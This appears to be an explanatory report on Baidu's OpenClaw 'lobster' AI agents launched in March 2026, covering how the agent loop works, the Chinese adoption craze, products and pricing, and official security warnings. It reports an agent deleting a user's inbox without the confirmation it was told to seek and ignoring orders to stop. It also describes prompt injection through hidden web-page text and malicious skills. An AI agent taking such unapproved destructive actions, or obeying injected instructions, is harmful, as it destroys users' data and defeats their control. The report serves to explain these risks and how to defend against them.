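# Baidu's OpenClaw "lobster" agents of March 2026

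## OpenClaw and what Baidu announced on 17 March 2026

The Chinese search company Baidu presented a set of AI agents in Beijing on 17 March 2026. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Baidu has agents for the cloud, phones, desktop computers and smart speakers. It calls them "lobsters", after the red lobster in the logo of OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that became a craze in China in February and March 2026. Some of Baidu's lobsters run OpenClaw, while the desktop program, DuMate, is Baidu's own software with a similar design.

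OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files, browser, apps and chat accounts, so that the model's output can trigger actions there. It has no model of its own. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026), a Fortune article, describes it as a harness: the user picks a base model to do the reasoning, and OpenClaw adds instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of earlier work. Because the model and the harness are separate, a company can sell an agent that uses someone else's model, as Baidu does.

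### How an OpenClaw agent handles a request

A user who is away from home might use a chat app to ask the agent to find the electricity bill in their downloads folder and put its due date in their calendar. OpenClaw is running on the home computer that holds the folder.

The message first reaches the gateway, a program that runs continuously on that computer and passes everything between the chat apps, the model and the tools. An introductory book from Tsinghua University Press describes it as the general dispatcher, which also checks permissions and stores data locally. The gateway assigns the message to a session (one continuing conversation) and handles its requests one at a time so that they do not interfere with each other.

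Next the harness assembles what the model will read. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop*, this includes OpenClaw's basic instructions, files of standing background, and a description of the installed skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent to use a service or do a type of task. The harness also includes the conversation so far. A tutorial, freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, calls this step the most consequential engineering decision in any such system, because the model has access to the user's history and its own capabilities only if the harness includes them.

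The harness sends the package to the base model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. The model can return text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and the values to run it with. For the electricity bill, the model first returns a call to list the files in the downloads folder. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the harness checks that the values fit the tool's required format, runs the tool, and adds the list of files to the context. Then the harness calls the model again.

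With the file names in the context, the model returns a call to read the file that looks like a bill. The harness reads the file and sends back the text. The model's third response is a call to create a calendar entry on the 28th. After the calendar confirms the entry, the model writes its fourth response to the user in ordinary text, saying that the bill is due on the 28th and that the date is in the calendar. A response without a tool call normally ends the run, so the harness delivers the message to the chat app and saves the session record. Programmers call this pattern a ReAct loop, short for reasoning and acting.

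A plain chatbot would handle the same request in a single pass. It could explain how to search a folder, or find the due date in a bill the user had uploaded, but the user would have to do the rest. The agent made four model calls and ran three tools. Each call also included the material from earlier calls, which is why agents use so many tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure and bill model use. A run can also last far longer than a chat reply. OpenClaw's current documentation gives a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt with a given model.

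An agent's mistakes also have different consequences from a chatbot's. If the model picks last year's bill, a chatbot gives the user a wrong date, but the agent writes that date into the calendar and may plan around it. The text of the bill also enters the same context as the user's instructions, so a hostile file or web page can insert its own instructions. Official Chinese warnings that spring included this danger. A safeguard naturally belongs between the model's request and the harness's action, and OpenClaw lets developers add a check there that inspects each tool call and can block it.

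### From weekend project to Chinese craze

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) dated OpenClaw's first commit, the earliest saved change to the code, to 25 November 2025. Steinberger, writing on the OpenClaw blog about two months after that commit, also placed the birth of "Clawd" in November, after a weekend project he had called WhatsApp Relay. The trade newspaper China Electronics News, 中国电子报 (2026), gave a later release date of early January 2026, which probably reflects the project's change of name to Clawdbot at the start of that month.

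The project soon changed names again. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger to reconsider the name. He and the project's followers chose Moltbot during a brainstorm at five in the morning, because lobsters moult as they grow. He never quite liked the name, and at the end of January he replaced it with OpenClaw. The lobster remained the mascot throughout.

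Few people outside programming circles noticed the software in its first two months. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces its rise in popularity to a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January. By the time the project was last renamed, more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given it a star, a kind of public bookmark. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors on 15 February, and China Electronics News put the number of stars above 250,000 in March.

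OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author, Steinberger, in mid-February but did not acquire OpenClaw. Some reports say it did, including *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng, 2026), a China Daily article. Steinberger announced on his own site that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". He wrote that he could see it becoming a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building one and did not want to do so again. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the project would live in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Because the code stayed open source, Baidu and its competitors could build products on it without asking OpenAI.

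China's large technology companies took up OpenClaw within weeks. Baidu was early, letting users start OpenClaw with one tap in its main app from 14 February, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases DuClaw as its 'OpenClaw', joining fierce Chinese AI race* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com all adopted OpenClaw or something derived from it. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies with a single founder and shareholder, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-based advances in robotics and industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* cites a count by the security firm SecurityScorecard, which by mid-March had found 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States.

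Users came to describe setting up an agent and training it by use as "raising a lobster". The agent does adapt, but the loop described above doesn't change the base model. Instead, the harness accumulates saved conversations, background files and skills, and feeds them back to the model later. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who was raising a lobster, told Reuters he hoped that an agent would organise his specialised knowledge of the industry better than a chatbot could (*OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, 2026).

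For someone like him, the obstacle was installation. A user who wanted OpenClaw on a rented server had to set up the server, choose a system image, and enter an API key, the credential that links the software to a paid model account. People began selling installation help, charging 50 to 300 yuan for remote help and around 500 yuan for a home visit. The big companies offered the same help for free. Nearly 1,000 people lined up with their laptops outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in the first week of March.

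On Wednesday 11 March, people queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing for help with installing OpenClaw. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes news sites and social media awash with footage from outside Tencent's and Baidu's buildings. On the day of the Baidu queue, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against putting OpenClaw on work devices. Baidu's cloud division launched DuClaw the same day. TechNode's *Baidu launches zero deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* (2026) reported that this OpenClaw service runs in a web browser, with no server to set up and no key to enter, so users did not need help installing it. They could choose base models from four other Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

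### The event of 17 March

Six days later, Baidu showed its lobsters together at an AI Day session. Another line of people with laptops formed outside its offices. Shen Dou, the executive vice-president who runs the cloud division, gave the main speech. The company presented the products as a complete household set, including a "cloud lobster", a "phone lobster" and a "desktop lobster".

| Product | Form | Launch in 2026 | Where it runs |
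|---|---|---|---|
| DuClaw | Cloud service | 11 March | Baidu's servers; the user needs only a browser |
| RedClaw | Phone app | 12 March, as Red Finger Operator | A cloud phone: an Android phone simulated on a server |
| DuMate | Desktop program | 17 March | The user's computer, with access to local and cloud files |
| Xiaodu lobster | Voice assistant | 17 March | A smart speaker takes the command and an OpenClaw agent carries it out |
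| Security lobster | Security product | 17 March | Alongside the agents it protects |
| Skills | Add-on packages | Search skill before the event, several others on 17 March | Inside a user's agent, which calls Baidu's services |

Some of what Baidu presented at the event was already available. DuClaw had been open to the public for six days. The phone app had been out for five days as Red Finger Operator and was renamed RedClaw on the day. Baidu's search skill had been in ClawHub, the public catalogue of OpenClaw skills, for at least a week and had passed 45,000 downloads. China Electronics News listed the cloud, phone and security lobsters together and called only DuMate "brand-new", describing it as Baidu's own development. So the main additions were DuMate and the speaker, and the speaker was less finished than the staging implied. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, carrying a Reuters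 report, wrote that Xiaodu, Baidu's smart-device unit, "will integrate" OpenClaw into its speakers.

In Xiaodu's demonstration, the most concrete part of the day, an employee asked the smart speaker to have the lobster order a McDonald's coffee. 青山 (2026) reported in *“家用小龙虾” 上线*, for the news site Huanqiu, that the agent responded swiftly, opened the right app and completed the order. Reuters reported that almost two minutes went by before the order was ready for payment. The two accounts are compatible, but the Reuters one is more useful because it gives a duration and makes clear that payment was still to come. Such a delay is expected from the agent loop, since an agent may need a fresh call to the model at each screen, while a person who knows the app taps through a menu in seconds. The employee presented the delay as a strength, telling the audience that a lot of work was going on in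 the background.

Shen said the technology "could become an operating-system-level capability for a new era" that would open up almost all hardware and remove the barriers between devices. An operating system such as Windows or Android sits between programs and hardware, so a program can print a page without code written for that particular printer. In Shen's picture, an agent would sit in a similar way between a person's request and all the apps and devices that might help fulfil it. He named three trends that pointed this way. Skills would break conventional software into smaller pieces. Data from people's use of OpenClaw would improve the models, which would attract more use. And OpenClaw would get past more of the barriers between systems, at lower cost.

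One weakness of the comparison is that the maker of an operating system sets the terms on which programs reach the hardware, while OpenClaw can use only the access that the owner of an app or device allows. Reuters raised this problem in its account of the event, noting that the companies whose apps an agent must use sometimes compete with each other. McDonald's gains a sale when an agent orders coffee, but a rival internet company with its own agent has less reason to let Baidu's agent in.

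Shen also acknowledged the agent's flaws. "This lobster is still not perfect," he said. "It makes mistakes, takes detours and sometimes even complicates simple things." That last point is in some tension with his remark at the same event that OpenClaw was an important direction for "making the complex world simpler". But he accurately described how such agents fail. A model that chooses one step at a time, using only the context it has, can take a poor first step and then need several more to recover, and the user pays for the tokens used in all of them.

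### Baidu's position before the launch

Baidu had reasons to move fast with a product that one of its executives called imperfect. In 2023 it took an early lead among Chinese companies with Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, but lost it as ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen surged in popularity. The Standard presents the lobsters as an attempt to regain ground. Gordon, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that Doubao has 315 million users and Yuanbao has 109 million.

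Baidu's position was better than those figures can make it look. KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*, published the month before the event, counted Ernie among the three remaining main contenders, with Doubao and Qwen, and left out Yuanbao. It cited a January Wall Street Journal report that Ernie had passed 200 million monthly users, while Alibaba had claimed more than 100 million monthly users for Qwen. The article gave Doubao more than 100 million daily users, which is much harder to reach because a monthly total includes people who open the app only once that month. Baidu had also put its AI inside the search service that people already used, while its competitors were building new apps. Many of the 200 million were probably there for the search, and Ernie was no longer the chatbot that people chose first.

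Agents offered a fresh start in a market where no company had yet won. They also offered revenue of a kind that a free chatbot does not bring in, because an agent in the cloud needs a server to run on and consumes tokens with every turn of the loop. Investors were already rewarding companies for this prospect. At one point in March the stock market valued MiniMax, a start-up with $79 million in annual revenue, above Baidu, which took in more than 230 times as much. Inside Baidu the interest went to the top. Song Lu, a vice-president in the cloud division, said at the event that OpenClaw had caught the attention of the company's most senior leaders, including its founder, Robin Li, according to Deep News' *What Does OpenClaw Signify?*

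The competitors that had overtaken Baidu in chatbots were developing agents just as quickly. Tencent released WorkBuddy, an office agent compatible with OpenClaw's core skills, on 9 March. In the same week it was testing QClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's computer and that users control through WeChat. Alibaba unveiled Wukong, an agent platform for businesses, on 17 March, the same day as Baidu's announcement. It planned to build Wukong into DingTalk, a workplace app with more than 20 million client organisations.

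## Security warnings about OpenClaw and Baidu's security lobster

Baidu launched its agents during a run of official warnings about OpenClaw. Between 10 and 22 March 2026, at least five Chinese state bodies published alerts or advice on the software's risks, while the governments of Longgang and Wuxi were using grants to encourage its use. The warnings covered hostile text that an agent reads, malicious skills, installations open to the internet, stolen keys, and mistakes that destroy data.

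The security company Trend Micro argues in *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* that most of these dangers come with agents in general, and that OpenClaw amplifies them through its lasting memory, broad permissions and user-controlled settings. If so, they also apply to DuMate, even though Baidu wrote that program itself.

### How the risks follow from the agent loop

In a prompt injection attack, an agent mistakes text hidden in a web page, message or file for an instruction. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same context, and no label reliably marks which of them to obey. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to open the agent's settings file and send the contents to a certain address. The model may return a call to read the file and then a call to send it.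 Both calls are correctly formed, so a harness that checks only the format will run them. On 10 March, China's internet emergency centre, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick OpenClaw into exposing system keys, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*.

A malicious skill gives an attacker a second way in. A skill's instructions also enter the context, and some skills include code that runs with all the agent's permissions. According to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026), CNCERT had already identified several malicious skills that could steal keys, install backdoors and add the computer to a botnet, a group of machines that an attacker controls remotely. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI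 agents*, that small permission mistakes can grow quickly in OpenClaw. OpenClaw chooses when to use a skill and how to combine it with others, whereas a person decides when to open an ordinary app.

There were already too many skills for any catalogue's staff to inspect by hand. The Chinese security company Qi'anxin counted nearly 750,000 of them on four large platforms in mid-March, with 21,000 more appearing each day, and projected more than 8 million within a year, Huanqiu reported. The projection assumes that a daily rate measured at the height of a craze would last all year, and Qi'anxin published it alongside a security product of its own.

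Attackers don't need to trick the model if they can reach the gateway. Shanghai Jian Qiao University (上海建桥学院) told staff and students in *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* that older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, when they should have accepted them only from the same computer. It put the number of installations exposed to the internet at more than 340,000 worldwide. SecurityScorecard found only about 134,000 active copies in China and the United States together, so the higher figure may include copies no longer in use. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院大学) added in *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* that the gateway required no login by default, so a stranger who found one could give the agent instructions.

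Closing the gateway to outsiders was not always enough either. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC), describes a flaw that let a malicious website take over a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. The centre rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Versions from 29 January onwards fix it, and the centre knew of no attacks on the state's networks.

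An agent's keys are worth stealing because it needs so many. It uses an API key each time it calls the base model, and other credentials for mail, calendar and chat accounts. The Academy's university warned that OpenClaw kept its API keys in a plain-text settings file, so an intruder could read them at once. A thief with a stolen model key can run up token charges on the owner's account. A programmer in Shenzhen received a bill for 12,000 yuan (about $1,700) on his third day with OpenClaw, according to a newspaper account that Huanqiu carried. OpenClaw's developers partly fixed the key problem in their 31 August release. The agent now requests a key through a masked prompt and keeps it out of the chat record, as 字母榜 (2026) reported in *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里*.

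The last risk arises without an attacker, when a model misreads a request and the harness carries out the resulting tool call as it would a correct one. CNCERT called this "misoperation" and gave the deletion of emails and core production data as examples. Shanghai Jian Qiao University noted that such errors are especially common with small or old base models, which matters to anyone choosing a cheaper model to save on tokens.

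### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known mistake of this kind happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Deep News' *Deconstructing Baidu's Isolation Approach in "Shrimp Farming"* recounts that she had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it emptied her inbox anyway. Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) gives a longer account without naming her. She had tested the agent for weeks on a simulated mail system before giving it her real account. When it began deleting messages at high speed, she could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to her computer "like a bomb disposal expert".

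The likely cause is how the harness assembles the context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Fudan's account suggests that the large volume of email triggered this compression and that the instruction to ask first was lost. The next call to the model would then have contained the task and the emails, but not that instruction. This would also explain why weeks of testing did not reveal the problem, if the simulated inbox was too small to fill the context.

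If that diagnosis is right, repeating the instruction more firmly would have helped little, because it existed only as text that the harness could summarise away. A rule in the harness would have survived. For example, a check on tool calls could have held each deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of what the model's context contained.

Yue's story also circulated in China without her name. On 11 March, when a hashtag about the first lobster owners uninstalling their agents was trending, Huanqiu published an account of a man who had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing without permission. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored his repeated orders to stop. The details match Yue's case so closely that this is probably a retelling of it. By then, some people were charging to remove OpenClaw, while others charged to install it at home.

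### What the Chinese authorities asked for

In an alert on 10 March, CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) places CNCERT under the national internet regulator. CNCERT asked organisations and individuals to tighten network controls, protect their credentials, be strict about plug-in sources, and keep up with security updates. It also noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms, which include Baidu's, were offering one-click installation of OpenClaw.

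More detailed advice followed on 11 March, the day Baidu launched DuClaw. The industry ministry runs a platform for sharing information on software flaws, known as the NVDB, which had first raised concerns about OpenClaw on 5 February. Working with agent providers and security companies, it now published a list of "six dos and six don'ts", an event that Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) covered in English. The full Chinese text, which Huanqiu reprinted, asks users to:

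- install the latest official version and avoid copies from third parties;
- keep the agent off the open internet;
- give it only the permissions a task needs, and never an administrator account;
- read a skill's code before installing it, and refuse any skill that asks for a password or tells them to download a ZIP file or run a script;
- stay away from unfamiliar websites and untrusted documents;
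- check regularly for flaws and leave detailed logging switched on.

The NVDB also asked companies to run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, ban unapproved copies, and keep complete records of what each agent does. For software development and maintenance, it recommended a sandbox, a list of forbidden commands, and human approval for important operations. For financial trading, it also wanted an emergency cut-off, since an agent that goes wrong might keep placing orders.

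Some of this advice is hard to follow. A retired worker who needs help to install OpenClaw cannot review a skill's code. Avoiding untrusted documents rules out much of what people want an agent for, such as reading incoming mail or searching the web. Even keeping OpenClaw up to date was demanding. 字母榜 counted 106 stable releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days. A major update on 24 March disabled many plug-ins, including the one for WeChat, according to DoNews' *openclaw*, a running list of headlines. Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told reporters that updating repairs known flaws but does not remove the risk. He recommended minimal permissions, active defence and continuous auditing, Huanqiu reported.

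State employers faced firmer limits. Bloomberg reported a warning about work devices, which the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* described as a ban. The central bank issued a separate warning on AI in the financial sector. Private companies set similar limits. DoNews reported on 18 March that ByteDance had barred employees from installing OpenClaw in core production systems, required strict settings on office computers, and recommended an in-house alternative called ByteClaw.

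Two more alerts came out around 13 March. A cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security said that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. It also warned that an agent's permission controls could fail during a task, letting the agent take unauthorised actions or ignore its user. GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026) reported that the national research centre for industrial information security had issued a warning for factories. An agent with control over production, the centre said, could issue a wrong command and halt a line or wreck equipment. It advised manufacturers, in principle, not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions. The centre also counted more than 80 publicly known flaws in the software, according to 环球网.

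On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a joint safety guide, which Cui (2026) summarised in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. The two organisations advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, to keep it off their everyday work computers, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. They asked cloud providers to carry out security assessments, strengthen basic protection for rented servers, build in safeguards, and protect customers' data and the software supply chain. The advice favours companies that can supply a ready-made isolated environment, as Baidu does with the hosted agents and cloud phones it sells.

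All of this was advice except the limits on state employers' office computers, and none of it settled who is liable when an agent does harm. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan, said that if an agent caused an international dispute, there would be no precedent for deciding whether the model's developer, the agent's developer, the platform, the user or the government was responsible. In May, Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued its own *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

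### Qihoo 360 and the key in the installer

Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, left a secret key of its own in the installation package for 360 Security Claw, its OpenClaw-based assistant. Before the release, the company had published a guide to installing OpenClaw safely. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, had also warned in interviews that uncontrolled agents could be induced to leak passwords and API keys, as 环球网's *官方频发“龙虾”风险提示,360推出OpenClaw安全部署指南* reported.

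The key was the private half of an SSL certificate. The certificate lets a program confirm that the server it connects to is genuine, but only if the private key stays secret. This was a wildcard certificate, which covers all the subdomains of a web address at one level. Anyone who extracted the key from the installer and could get between a user and the server could have posed as 360 and read or altered their traffic. If that traffic included the model's tool calls, an attacker could have changed the agent's actions without injecting any text into its context. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the case as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

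On 17 March, the day of Baidu's event, 360 blamed an error in the release process and said that it had revoked the certificate. The mistake was unrelated to language models, since any program can ship with the wrong file in it. The company did have expertise. Five days later, DoNews reported that OpenClaw's founder had confirmed a serious flaw that 360 had discovered in the gateway. But a product meant to make an agent safer also adds code, servers and keys that its customers have to trust.

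In June, Zhou told reporters that an agent's ability to change itself creates uncertainty that companies will be unable to resolve inside their own networks, according to 新京报's *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026). He had a commercial interest in this claim because he was now promoting a system for finding software flaws, but he was also giving up on "security lobsters", a product category that his company had helped start three months earlier.

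### What is known of Baidu's security lobster

Baidu's security lobster (安全虾) is the least documented of its lobster agents. China Electronics News included it in the March line-up, but Baidu's own list of its agent ecosystem, as reported by The Standard from the same event, does not include it. It is unclear from public accounts whether the security lobster scans skills, blocks tool calls or monitors network traffic, whether it protects only Baidu's agents or any copy of OpenClaw, and whether it is for households or companies. No test results or user numbers have appeared.

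Baidu's "security lobster" may share some features with competitors' products, though this is a guess based on the product category. Tencent added a "lobster manager" to its PC security program on 13 March, with a sandbox, real-time protection, a vulnerability scanner and a record of the agent's behaviour. Qi'anxin's "lobster security companion", released three days later, combines protection on the user's device, on the network and in the cloud.

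ClawHub hosts a skill with Baidu's name on it, *baidu-skill-guard*. According to its listing, an agent must run it before installing any other skill. The guard sends a request to a security-checking service and receives a risk rating. No public source connects the skill with the security lobster. An individual account, chengbo, published it, and ClawHub's scan flagged it as suspicious. The flag does not prove bad intent, since instructions to intercept every installation resemble those in a malicious skill.

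The guard also has a weakness that rewording can't fix. Because it is a skill, its rule that every installation "MUST" pass through a check is just text in the model's context. The model usually follows such text, but it can overlook it, or the text can be lost when the context is compressed, as probably happened to Yue's instruction. A check in the harness or on the catalogue's servers would not depend on the model following the rule.

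### Four questions for any safeguard

Little is known about the security lobster, so Baidu's agents have to rely on their own safeguards. The official advice and the two incidents suggest four questions to ask about each agent.

The damage an agent can do, whether through an attack or a mistake, depends on what it can access. The NVDB advised opening only the folders a task requires. Baidu restricts access in DuMate with a sandbox on the user's computer, while RedClaw and DuClaw keep the work off the user's devices. Every restriction involves a tradeoff because, as Shea-Blymyer told Goldman, more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

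The NVDB said that a person should confirm before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. The harness has to enforce this pause, as Yue's case illustrates. Deep News warned that a user who faces a long series of small confirmations may stop making decisions and passively approve each one. A prompt before every tap on a screen could therefore protect the user less than a single prompt before payment.

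Without a log of the agent's actions, a company cannot tell whether a file was deleted because of a hidden instruction, a bad skill or the model's own error. The log is useful only if it includes the tool calls and their results, since the agent's final message to the user may leave out what went wrong. The log is also a target for attackers, and the police ministry's centre warned that OpenClaw could store both chat records and keys in plain text.

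When OpenClaw runs at home, the files stay on the user's computer, but the harness sends whatever it places in the context to the base model's provider. With a hosted agent, the hosting company holds the working files and often the login sessions too. Deep News described this as a transfer of trust from the user's machine to the security of the cloud. The guide of 22 March advised people to keep sensitive personal data out of OpenClaw entirely. Someone who wants an agent to book a train or answer mail has to share such data and rely on the provider to protect it.

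## DuClaw in the cloud and in Xiaodu smart speakers

DuClaw is OpenClaw running on Baidu's servers. Subscribers reach it through a web page, so they don't have to install it. The Xiaodu lobster lets people reach an OpenClaw agent by talking to a smart speaker instead of using a phone or computer.

### From a rented server to a web page

DuClaw saves users the work of installing OpenClaw by hand, which Baidu describes in a guide updated on 23 March 2026. The user first installs Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, and then types a command that downloads OpenClaw itself. The user then creates a settings file in a hidden folder and pastes in almost 50 lines of configuration, including the web address of the model service, the name of the model, the amount of text it can read at once, and the user's API key. A final command starts the agent and keeps it running in the background. A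 mistyped key or a missing bracket in the settings file is enough to make the setup fail.

To rent a server, the customer also had to choose a machine and a system image, a ready-made copy of a disk from which the server starts. If the image held only an operating system, the customer then had to install OpenClaw through a remote command line. Once installed, the agent ran day and night, and it stayed off the owner's everyday computer, as the official safety advice recommended.

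Baidu's cloud division had automated most of this a month before DuClaw. On 9 February it introduced a simplified set-up, which Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) described in *百度智能云推出OpenClaw极速简易部署方案*. Customers still rented a small server, but they could choose an image with OpenClaw preinstalled, and the system installed the rest and started the agent. They then picked a model from a list, and Qianfan, Baidu's platform for AI models, created the API key and entered it in the settings. They could also link the agent to the chat apps Feishu, DingTalk, WeCom and QQ.

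Baidu next added OpenClaw to its main app, which people already used to search the web. CNBC's *China’s Baidu adds OpenClaw AI into search app for 700 million users* (2026) reported that users who opted in could message the agent to schedule things, organise files or write code. CNBC expected the feature to launch late on Friday 13 February, while Baidu dates the launch to 14 February. The 700 million in the headline is Baidu's figure for the app's monthly users, not the number who tried OpenClaw.

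By the time DuClaw appeared on 11 March, Baidu's customers no longer had to create an API key or install anything by hand. DuClaw's main change was that customers no longer rented, saw or maintained a server. This should also spare subscribers from keeping up with OpenClaw's updates, which were coming out about every two days.

At launch, DuClaw worked only in a browser, and Baidu planned to add WeCom, DingTalk and Feishu later, according to CnTechPost. Customers who had rented a server in February could already message an agent from those apps. ByteDance had released ArkClaw, its own hosted version of OpenClaw, two days before DuClaw.

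### Models and skills at launch

DuClaw subscribers could switch between models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi-K2.5), Zhipu (GLM-5) and MiniMax (MiniMax-M2.5). Saved conversations and skills stayed in the harness, so a user could give routine work to a cheap model and switch to a stronger one for a difficult task without starting again.

Baidu had built China's first rival to ChatGPT, but it promoted DuClaw with competitors' models. Its own Ernie models do not appear in the launch reports, although TechNode introduced its list of models with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. Ernie later joined the models in the subscription that Baidu sold with DuClaw.

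DuClaw also came with skills for Baidu's search engine, its encyclopaedia Baike and its academic search service, so a new user could ask for research without installing anything from ClawHub. Users who added no other skills avoided one of the dangers in the official warnings.

Samer pointed out in *Baidu Put OpenClaw in Smart Speakers* that DuClaw was for China only and had no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Samer writes for a company that sells OpenClaw hosting elsewhere, so has an interest in the comparison.

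### What the subscription included

The first month cost 17.8 yuan ($2.59), and each month after that cost the normal price of 142 yuan, about eight times as much. Samer gives the price as about $2.50 a month without mentioning that this was an introductory offer.

This price covered DuClaw together with the Qianfan Coding Plan, a subscription to AI models that Baidu designed for programmers. The plan has no token allowance. It limits requests instead, and an agent makes a request each time the harness calls the model. idctalk's *百度智能云千帆Coding Plan购买教程及优惠方案*, a reseller's guide, lists two versions:

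| Version | Monthly price | Requests per 5 hours | Requests per week | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 40 yuan | about 1,200 | about 9,000 | about 18,000 |
| Pro | 200 yuan | about 6,000 | about 45,000 | about 90,000 |

DuClaw's bundle probably included Lite, because Pro alone costs more than the whole bundle. Subtracting the price of Lite leaves 102 yuan for the hosting. That is within the 50 to 200 yuan a month that Global Voices gives as the server cost of a self-run lobster.

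The electricity bill task described earlier took four calls to the model, so Lite would cover about 4,500 such tasks a month. According to Token Plan, a website that tracks AI subscriptions, each call to GLM-5 counts as three requests against the allowance at busy times and two at other times, while a call to Kimi-K2.5 counts as one. Lite would therefore cover only about 1,500 of these tasks on GLM-5 at busy times. The site's list includes models newer than DuClaw, so these rates may not have applied in March.

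The monthly limit of 18,000 requests gives only an upper bound on token use. Baidu's installation guide sets the context for the plan's model at 98,304 tokens, so if every request filled it, the month's total would be almost 1.8 billion tokens. Most requests are far shorter, so real use would be a small fraction of that.

The Coding Plan counts requests, which suits agents because their calls get longer as a task goes on. Someone who pays by the token pays more for each successive step, but a Coding Plan subscriber uses the same allowance for every call, and Baidu bears the cost of the long ones.

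Heavy users therefore had the most to gain. Global Voices puts the token bill for a self-run lobster at 30 to 80 yuan a month for light use and tens to hundreds of yuan a day for real work. At 50 yuan a day, 20 working days would cost 1,000 yuan, seven times DuClaw's normal price. A light user could pay less by running OpenClaw on a computer they already owned. The request limits also protect against the sort of runaway bill that the programmer in Shenzhen received. An agent stuck in a loop on Lite would hit the five-hour limit after about 1,200 requests.

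The 17.8 yuan price probably did not cover Baidu's costs for an active subscriber. On 18 March, a week after the launch, the cloud division announced that it would raise its AI computing prices by 5 to 30% from 18 April, citing growing demand and higher costs, DoNews reported. The announcement concerned computing and file storage, and may not have changed what DuClaw's subscribers paid.

### What hosting protects

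DuClaw runs on Baidu's servers, so it cannot open a folder on the subscriber's computer. To have it read an electricity bill, the subscriber would need to upload the bill or connect an account that contains it. If DuClaw deletes an uploaded file by mistake, the original on the subscriber's computer survives, and a malicious skill cannot take over that computer.

Hosting an agent limits the damage it can do to a user's files and devices, but it doesn't protect connected accounts. If Summer Yue had given a hosted agent access to her mail, it could have emptied her inbox just as thoroughly, because the messages were on a mail server. She might also have found it harder to stop, because it wouldn't have been running on her own computer. Protecting a mail or calendar account requires a check on the agent's tool calls. When DuClaw launched, CnTechPost and TechNode described its models, skills and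 ease of use, but neither mentioned an approval step before deletions or a log that subscribers could inspect.

### Ordering a coffee by voice

Xiaodu already had a voice assistant, Chaoneng Xiaodu, which it upgraded in November 2025 to work with images and gestures as well as speech. China Daily reported that the upgrade would reach Xiaodu's speakers, cameras and glasses. The lobster was meant to add the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Claw Times, a website about OpenClaw, argued that the first wave of smart speakers stalled because their assistants could do little beyond timers, weather and music.

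A speaker only has to detect its name, turn the request into text or send the recording to a server that does so, and read out the reply. The agent almost certainly runs elsewhere, since OpenClaw needs a computer that can run its gateway and tools. It receives a spoken request as a message, like one from a chat app.

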